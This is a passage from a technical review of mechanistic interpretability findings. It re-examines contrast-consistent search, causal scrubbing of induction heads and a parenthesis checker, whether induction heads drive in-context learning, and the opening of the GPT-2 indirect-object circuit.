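Some recent studies of attention heads include random heads as a control. *The Point of No Return* (2026), on deceptive reasoning, compares its selected heads with random sets of the same size, including sets from the same layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also compares its heads with random ones from the same layers. Both studies make the same kind of edit at the random heads as at the selected ones. This resembles Wang and Veitch's first comparison, which the truthfulness heads passed.

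The inference-time intervention result has been *reinterpreted*. Shifting the activations of the chosen heads does make the tested models more truthful, but this is no longer evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

### A truth direction without labels

Unlike Li and colleagues, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that doesn't require knowing which answers are true, because people may be unable to check the answers of more capable models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

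Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and add "Yes" to make one prompt, $x^+$, and "No" to make another, $x^-$. Save the model's activations for both. Then subtract the average over all "Yes" prompts from the first and the average over all "No" prompts from the second, so that the final word alone does not separate them. A linear probe turns each result into a probability $p$ that the prompt is true. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all questions:

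$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, so it penalizes a probe that always gives 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. With 0.5 for both, they are 0 and 0.25, for a loss of 0.25. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possibilities.

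Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had seen most of the datasets in training, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues noted that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's own answers, so the wrong answers may have confused the model rather than misled it.

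"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" argued that contrast-consistent search (CCS) works because few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy its consistency requirement. The paper called its results an initial step and its analysis of what CCS finds preliminary, and it did not test models that lie. One of its comparisons already raised doubts about the consistency explanation. Principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between paired activations finds the direction along which those differences vary most. It does not use the consistency loss, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy.

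### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe gives $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, the first term of the loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$ and the second is $\min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$. The probe's total loss is therefore zero, even though in this example it predicts only whether the question contains a z.

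They also proved that for any probe, there are others that give different answers but have the same loss. Replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ for both prompts of a question reverses the probe's answer to that question but doesn't change the loss, provided the second term treats 0 and 1 alike. Doing this for a suitable set of questions gives a probe with any desired pattern of answers.

The proofs show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and two smaller models. They trained 50 probes from different random starting points in each setting.

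In one experiment, Chinchilla had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair of prompts. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. PCA and a clustering method also mostly tracked the added word. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the information about them was still in the activations.

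Both prompts in a pair end with the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. A probe that predicts the word with a low loss has to detect a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Chinchilla's activations evidently contain such combinations, even though they are useless for the task.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice, rather than track a character's beliefs.

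Another test left Alice's opinion implicit. She sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla followed her on companies, while other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, her implicit opinion had no effect, and she had to repeat her explicit opinion several times before the methods followed it. The evidence is therefore weaker for instruction-tuned models.

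Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model would have few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many groups helps a model predict internet text. They speculate that future methods will avoid distractions like "Banana" but still confuse a model's knowledge with its representation of someone else's beliefs.

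### Repairs and later uses

Several researchers have tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, and adjusts the activations to remove distracting features before training the probe. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined why the original loss sometimes works. On five datasets where CCS reached 87% to 100% accuracy in Llama 2-7B, the confidence term alone still gave 81% to 100%, but the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The consistency requirement, which was the reason for expecting the probe to find truth, did little by itself. The confidence term pushed the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in carefully paired prompts truth is often one of these directions.

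Schouten and Bloem then reformulated CCS to find a ranked list of directions instead of one. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run (68%). One direction was related to truth, but they needed labels to confirm which one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly points out that even CCS depends on researchers building datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

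CCS has also fallen behind as a practical method. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS reached 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 67.0% on a set of mathematics problems, even with its best layer and the better of its two possible directions. A newer method that also uses no labels reached 90.9% and 77.0%. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by models, includes CCS among its detectors and uses labels to decide which side of the probe means "true". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still gives the original interpretation, describing CCS as extracting a model's "latent factual beliefs".

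Contrast-consistent search is also classed as *reinterpreted*. The method can answer many yes-or-no questions without labels, but mainly when truth is the most prominent difference between the paired prompts. The premise that few other features would satisfy the loss was false.

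## Causal scrubbing and the share of behaviour a hypothesis explains

Editing a fact or shifting a few attention heads tests one location at a time, but an explanation of a whole mechanism also implies that the parts of the model it leaves out do not matter. Researchers had mostly supported such explanations by looking at which tokens a head attends to and by ablating the components they thought important. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proposed an algorithm that tests a whole explanation at once, including its claims about what information each component processes, and gives it a single score. The main account of the method is *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the same team at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

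### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a simple computation, such as checking whether a number is greater than 3, and corresponds to a part of the model. The graph leaves out every part and connection that the researcher thinks plays no role.

In Redwood's example, a model receives three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and predicts a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether $z_1 > 3$, part B checks whether $z_2 > 3$, and part D checks whether at least one of these is true. Part C also feeds into D, but under this hypothesis neither C nor $z_3$ matters.

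If this is right, the researcher can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input at all. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. (The particular numbers below are invented.)

1. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its label, "true".
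2. D's check succeeds on this input, so pick another input on which it succeeds, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. On (1, 9, 2), A's check fails and B's succeeds. Pick a new input on which A's check fails, such as (2, 0, 8), another on which B's succeeds, such as (0, 7, 5), and a random one for C.
4. Continue down to the model's inputs. When computing A, for instance, take $z_2$ and $z_3$ from yet another random input, since only $z_1$ should matter.
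5. Compute the model's output from this patchwork and compare it with the label of the reference input. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so 0 is perfect. If the hypothesis is correct, the average loss should stay about the same, even though the model never processes the reference input.

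These swaps are resample ablations, applied in many places at once. Redwood Research prefers them to substituting zeros or averages because they remove a component's information about the particular input but leave its activation looking normal. The swaps can still cause spoofing, which affects how to interpret a low score.

### Loss recovered

The team turned the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

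$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss under a hypothesis that explains nothing. If the model's loss is 1.0 and the baseline is 3.0, a scrubbed loss of 1.5 recovers 1.5 of the 2.0 difference and scores 75%. A scrubbed loss of 3.4 is worse than the baseline and scores −20%. The score can also exceed 100%, so Chan and colleagues describe it as an aid for comparing losses and say it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

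A hypothesis that everything in the model matters allows no harmful swaps, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis is also specific. The score also depends on the baseline the researcher chooses.

### The simple account of induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so it should predict "ley" next. An induction head is an attention head that helps make this prediction. At the second "urs", it attends to the token after the first "urs" and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

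One head cannot do this alone, because the embedding of "ley" does not encode that "urs" came before it. The simple account, from Elhage and colleagues, uses two heads in successive layers.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "ley", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "urs".
2. An induction head in the second layer looks for a position where the preceding token matches the current token. At the second "urs", it finds "ley".
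3. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position, which raises its logit.

A head computes where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. It then moves a value vector. In the simple account, the query comes from the embedding of the current token, the key from the previous-token head, and the value from the embedding of the token to copy.

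The Redwood team tested this on a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They found two induction heads and a previous-token head by looking at attention patterns. They then chose web text ending in tokens after which induction is often a good guess, whether or not it was right in each case. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text as input, the loss rose to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase, which measures how much the heads contribute.

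The evidence was good by the usual standard, because the attention patterns looked right and removing the heads' information hurt performance. But scrubbing everything outside the simple account recovered only 35%, giving a loss of about 0.194. When the claims were tested separately, the one about values recovered 90%, the one about keys 79%, and the one about queries 51%. The queries depend on much more than the current token's embedding, which neither the attention patterns nor the ablation had shown.

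The team then broadened the hypothesis in steps.

| Version | What changed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple account | | 35% |
| 1 | All first-layer heads may contribute, but with attention patterns from an unrelated text. Queries and values use the current token and keys use the previous one | 62% |
| 2 | Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| 3 | For queries and keys, the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token run without swaps | 91% |
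| 4 | As version 2, but for queries the three heads count as attending only to the current token | 86% |
| 5 | As version 4, but for keys the previous-token head's attention pattern comes from a similar kind of position | 89% |

Version 3 scored highest, but it leaves four heads entirely unexplained, so the team wanted a more specific hypothesis. The last version distinguishes two kinds of position because the previous-token head behaves unusually at some of them, such as after quotation marks and after "a" or "an". In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I".

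The original test did not allow for such exceptions. It replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with one from an unrelated text, which is stricter than most people would intend when they describe the mechanism in words. When the team asked some of the researchers behind a well-known paper on induction heads to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right. These specialists evidently didn't regard the two-head explanation as complete, even if shorter descriptions made it seem so.

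### The parenthesis checker

The second test concerned a small three-layer transformer trained to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. For example, "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not, although both contain equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A string is balanced if it passes both a count test, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a nesting test, which requires that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones when reading from the right.

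In earlier unpublished work, the team had concluded that the model computes both the count test and the nesting test. In their account, a first-layer head calculates, at each position, the share of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. MLP layers convert these shares into pass or fail results. Two later heads carry the count result to the position where the model gives its answer, and another carries the nesting result there.

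When the team scrubbed using only the claim about which later head carries which result, they recovered 88%. They recovered 93% after adding that the two count heads also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis. The 88% score alone did not show that the hypothesis was incomplete. The team remarked that such scores can be better or worse than others but are not obviously good or bad.

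Claims about how the model computes the results did less well, and the full hypothesis recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22. But 26% of the test strings were balanced, and a rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a lower loss:

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

The team's baseline was 4.30, the loss after randomly shuffling the labels. The last column of the table uses the same formula but with the constant guess as the baseline.

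| | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered, shuffled baseline | Recovered, constant-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Which heads carry which test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| The same, with the first-parenthesis check | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Adding how the model computes the count test | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Adding how it computes the nesting test | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
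| Adding both | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

The 72% is arithmetically correct, since (4.30 − 1.22)/4.30 is 0.716, but it looks high because the baseline loss of 4.30 is so large. The model is almost certain of every answer, and shuffling the labels makes it wrong 39% of the time. Its average loss on those wrong answers is about 11, which means it gives the right answer a probability far below 1 in 10,000. Even a constant guess would score 87% against this baseline.

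The scrubbed model gives the right answer for 82% of strings, compared with 74% for a constant guess, but its loss is higher because it is confident when it is wrong. One of the researchers later conceded that the write-up should have included the comparison with a constant guess. They expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess, but reported no experiment testing this. A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

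Redwood Research chose the shuffled baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes, including how confident they are. That aim is reasonable, but readers are likely to take "72% recovered" to mean that the hypothesis explains most of the model's success, and the comparison with the constant guess shows that it does not.

A low score doesn't show that most of a hypothesis is wrong either. Scrubbing the full hypothesis combines as many as 51 different inputs. For the nesting test, each position in the string comes from a different input, and a stray sign of imbalance at one position can make the model answer "unbalanced". An early version that recovered 77% had an average loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. A small mistake about what the model checks at each position can ruin the final answer because the algorithm repeats it at up to 40 positions.

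### False hypotheses that score well

In the parenthesis checker, adding detail to a hypothesis sometimes raised its score, although it should lower the score or leave it unchanged because it allows more swaps. When the team split the input to the nesting head into separate terms and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They judged the improvement illegitimate because mixing the terms had diluted signs of imbalance that the hypothesis did not account for, which hid the mistake.

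Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research described several problems with causal scrubbing. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can test a claim only if the dataset contains other inputs with the relevant property. A hypothesis can also score too well by ignoring parts of the model that work against the behaviour. Researchers are also allowed to redraw the model's computation as any graph with the same outputs before they test it, which Chan and colleagues call one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

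*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a later evaluation that Redwood supported, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the evaluators scrubbed hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The method worked as intended in this case. The correct order had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss rose as the order became more wrong.

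Causal scrubbing failed on a program that checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for two digits between 1 and 9. The evaluators tested the hypothesis that the program checks whether $x_0 > x_1$, which always gives the same answer, and the scrubbed loss was 0. The hypothesis correctly describes the program's output, but a reader could easily think the program compares the digits directly, when it computes their reciprocals first. Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers, replied that the method can distinguish such procedures if the hypothesis breaks them into steps. A hypothesis that treats the whole calculation as one step makes no claim about what happens within it, and the score does not penalize it for that.

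False hypotheses can also pass if their errors cancel. Suppose a model's loss is 0.2 on one input and 1.8 on another, and scrubbing reverses the two. The average stays at 1.0, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the model behaves differently on both inputs. The evaluators found that this happens mainly when the model's own loss is far from perfect. The parenthesis checker has almost no loss, so swaps can hardly improve any of its answers. Language models always have some loss, so the induction scores are more vulnerable to this problem.

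Comparing the loss on each input separately would expose many cases of cancellation. The Redwood researchers preferred the average loss because a hypothesis would otherwise also have to explain random noise in the model's answers. They suggested instead letting an adversary choose which of the permitted swaps to make, so that a hypothesis passes only if it holds up under the worst of them.

### How much the 35% counts against the simple account

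A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He had first taken them to mean that the explanations were seriously incomplete, but had since become "much more agnostic". He also regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and now saw it as a way to derive one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with the model's behaviour.

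In a later review, he said more firmly that the work had shown induction heads not to be the simple circuit many people claimed, and that scrubbing the GPT-2 circuit for predicting names had given mediocre results. He still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. In his view, few others adopted it because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, and the team gave up interpretability research partly because of these findings. Another commenter welcomed the method but worried that it sets the bar too high for something to count as a circuit. A reply to the review noted that an explanation of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under scrubbing.

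Allowing the heads to use more information raised the score from 35% to 89% with the same model, text and baseline. This is evidence against the simple account, whatever the exact meaning of 35%. It is harder to say how much of the simple account is wrong, because the strict treatment of attention patterns lowered its score, and the test covered only one small model without MLP layers.

The simple account of induction heads has been *reinterpreted*. The heads do attend to the token that followed an earlier match and raise its probability, but in this model they match on several tokens and rely on more first-layer heads than the two-head mechanism includes.

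## Induction heads as the source of in-context learning

Induction heads became well known mainly because of a broader claim than the one causal scrubbing tested. In-context learning is when a language model uses information in the prompt to do better, without any change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) presented what they called "preliminary and indirect evidence" that induction heads "might" account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Whether later evidence supports this claim depends heavily on what "in-context learning" means.

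### Two meanings of the term

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve the next one. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Researchers usually measure this ability by accuracy.

Olsson and colleagues meant something else. A model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, because it has more context to draw on. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference and write it so that higher is better:

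$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

If a model's loss were 2.6 at the 50th token and 2.2 at the 500th, the difference would be 0.4. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure of in-context learning because it is general and does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it cannot isolate specific behaviours.

Some of Olsson and colleagues' own observations suggest that their measure of in-context learning is a poor stand-in for few-shot ability. A tiny two-layer model scored about the same as one with 13 billion parameters, although few-shot ability improves with size. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, which the measure ignores. In small models, ablating most of the non-induction heads seemed to raise the score. They suggested that this damaged ordinary prediction and so left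 more for the context to contribute. A model can therefore score higher by getting worse at ordinary prediction.

### The training bump

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a random sequence of tokens, repeated it, and checked which heads used the first copy to predict the second. They did this for 34 models at many points during training.

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, then stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the otherwise smooth training loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning.

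This coincidence would be expected if induction heads caused the improvement, but something else that develops at the same time could also have caused it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that other heads that build on the output of earlier layers may form in the same window, and that in large models these could matter more than induction heads. The timing evidence is also coarser for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

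They therefore made two interventions. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each head's key at position $j$ became a mixture of the keys for the current and the previous token:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A head can now find the token that followed an earlier match without help from a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they otherwise did. This is better evidence than timing alone, although the change gives every head information about the previous token, which could also help other mechanisms.

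The second intervention was ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, partly because of the compute required. They rated their evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
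| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gave examples, from the largest model it studied, of induction heads that did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a text. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same abstract pattern as the current one. These examples made it plausible that induction heads could also explain few-shot learning, but there were only a few.

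Some later papers dropped the qualifications. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Olsson and colleagues "maintain" that induction heads are "primarily responsible" for in-context learning. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites their work as showing that ablating these heads "wipes out most in-context learning", and mentions neither the restriction to small models nor the unusual measure. A reader who takes "in-context learning" in its usual sense will wrongly conclude that Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads and saw few-shot learning disappear.

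### Heads that carry the task

In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers found that they could extract a vector from a model's activations on a few-shot prompt, add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, and get the model to perform the task anyway. They called this a function vector, and a function-vector head is an attention head that contributes to it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found function-vector heads like this:

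1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much this helps the model give the right answer.

In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap between the two groups was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, since in most models function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were at around the same percentiles for function-vector score.

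Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Ablating function-vector heads hurt performance more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random heads, but some of those induction heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads did about as much damage as ablating random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

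The result was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from the earlier one.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Step 3 selects those heads for their effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score only measures attention on random tokens. They selected and tested heads on different tasks, but this does not remove the advantage. They also attribute the contribution of heads that score high on both measures to the function-vector mechanism, but their control for overlap, which spares those heads from ablation, cannot show this.

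Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. This would not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, but then ablating the ones that do little induction should have been less harmful than it was.

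### Evidence that few-shot learning needs induction heads

The two meanings of the term cannot explain every disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, 2024) also measured few-shot accuracy and found large effects from induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Model size cannot explain the difference either, because both models are larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

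In one of their tasks, the model had to label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" if they repeated and "Bar" otherwise. Without examples, it did no better than chance (50%). The table gives percent accuracy with ten examples.

| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Top 1% of induction heads ablated | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Only the matching attention blocked in those heads | 65.3 | 72.1 |
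| Random 1% of heads ablated, from the same layers | 85.9 | 86.9 |

The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, ablating 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of the benefit of examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

The kind of task may be part of the explanation. The right label, "Foo" or "Bar", already appears in the prompt, so the model can answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. This does not work when the answer, such as "Cairo", is not in the prompt. Another possible explanation is that Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations. Blocking the matching attention may not isolate the induction mechanism, because in the letter task it mostly stopped heads from attending to earlier labels and punctuation, and function-vector heads also use the labels. In *Function-Vector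 Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026), the heads that supported the right answer put 34% to 52% of their attention on the labels. If some of the ablated heads were also function-vector heads, the block would have disabled that role too. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

### Training a model that copies less

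Ablation cannot determine what the training bump means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that showing a finished model needs a head is not evidence that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing this requires changing how the model is trained.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that had followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the tokens and left little training signal for copying. At the end of training, this model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. They also trained a control model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens at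 random. At that point, its copying accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model trained to copy less.

They tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require an answer of the "Cairo" kind. The model that copied less scored 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. In some of these tasks the right answer appears among the examples, so they repeated the test without such examples. The model that copied less then scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so some of the normal model's original score had come from copying.

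The normal model showed the sudden rise in token-loss difference, and the other model did not. But on tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model showed no sudden rise and was statistically indistinguishable from the other. The rise therefore seems to reflect mainly that a model has learned to copy. This supports what Olsson and colleagues claimed about their measure, but it undermines the inference from the rise to few-shot learning in general.

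The result also complicates the idea that induction heads develop into function-vector heads, because function-vector heads still formed in the model that copied less. A full set of strong induction heads is apparently not needed first. That model did keep some induction, with one head having a matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Accuracy was also low on many tasks (4% to 6% on translation), and the main results come from one training run per model, although a larger pair of models and two additional seeds showed similar trends.

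Inferring a cause from timing can work when a task requires only copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe how a minimal transformer trains on an artificial task. Three of these quantities together form an induction head. The loss fell as these three grew, and the head emerged slightly faster when the researchers removed the others.

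### Results from 2026

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three 3-billion-parameter-class models trained on the same text. As before, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while ablating induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. However, the two models that reused layers, either by duplicating them during training or by running the same block twice, relied more on induction heads for both abilities than the standard model did. The importance of induction heads therefore depends partly on how a model is built.

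Function-vector heads can have opposing effects. Wang studied three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on tasks where the model has to infer a rule from four labelled examples. Some of the heads that responded to the labels pushed the model towards the right answer, while others pushed it away. Ablating the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, ablating one group changed the margin between the two answers by −0.25 and ablating the other changed it by +0.29, but ablating both together had almost no effect. Ablating function-vector heads as a single group can therefore understate the effects of individual heads.

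It is also unclear how separate the two mechanisms are. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis included "fuzzy" matching, in which a head matches similar items as well as identical ones. If function-vector heads do a more abstract form of this matching, more of the original hypothesis would hold. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a finding that function-vector heads largely coincide with "symbolic induction heads", which match abstract patterns such as ABA, and tests the connection in Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86% on the ABA pattern and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With the vector still added, ablating the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA but left it at 89% on ABB. The function vector could therefore fully replace the output of these heads for ABB but only partly for ABA.

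The claim about in-context learning has been *narrowed*. Induction heads contribute to the token-loss difference and account for almost all of it in small attention-only models. They also seem to matter for few-shot tasks whose answers a model can copy from the prompt, but the evidence does not support treating them as the main source of few-shot learning in general.

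## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model also includes induction heads, although they don't copy the next token there. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word of a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary, who receives the milk, is the indirect object, while John is the subject. On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

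In "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022), Wang et al. proposed that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in three steps: it finds all the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed most of this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. As far as they knew, this was the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model from end to end, but they wrote that their tests pointed to remaining gaps in their understanding.

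### What each head passes on

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. In the table, the positions refer to the example prompt.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Mainly attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it was before |
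| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary", which raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | Does little unless the name movers are ablated |

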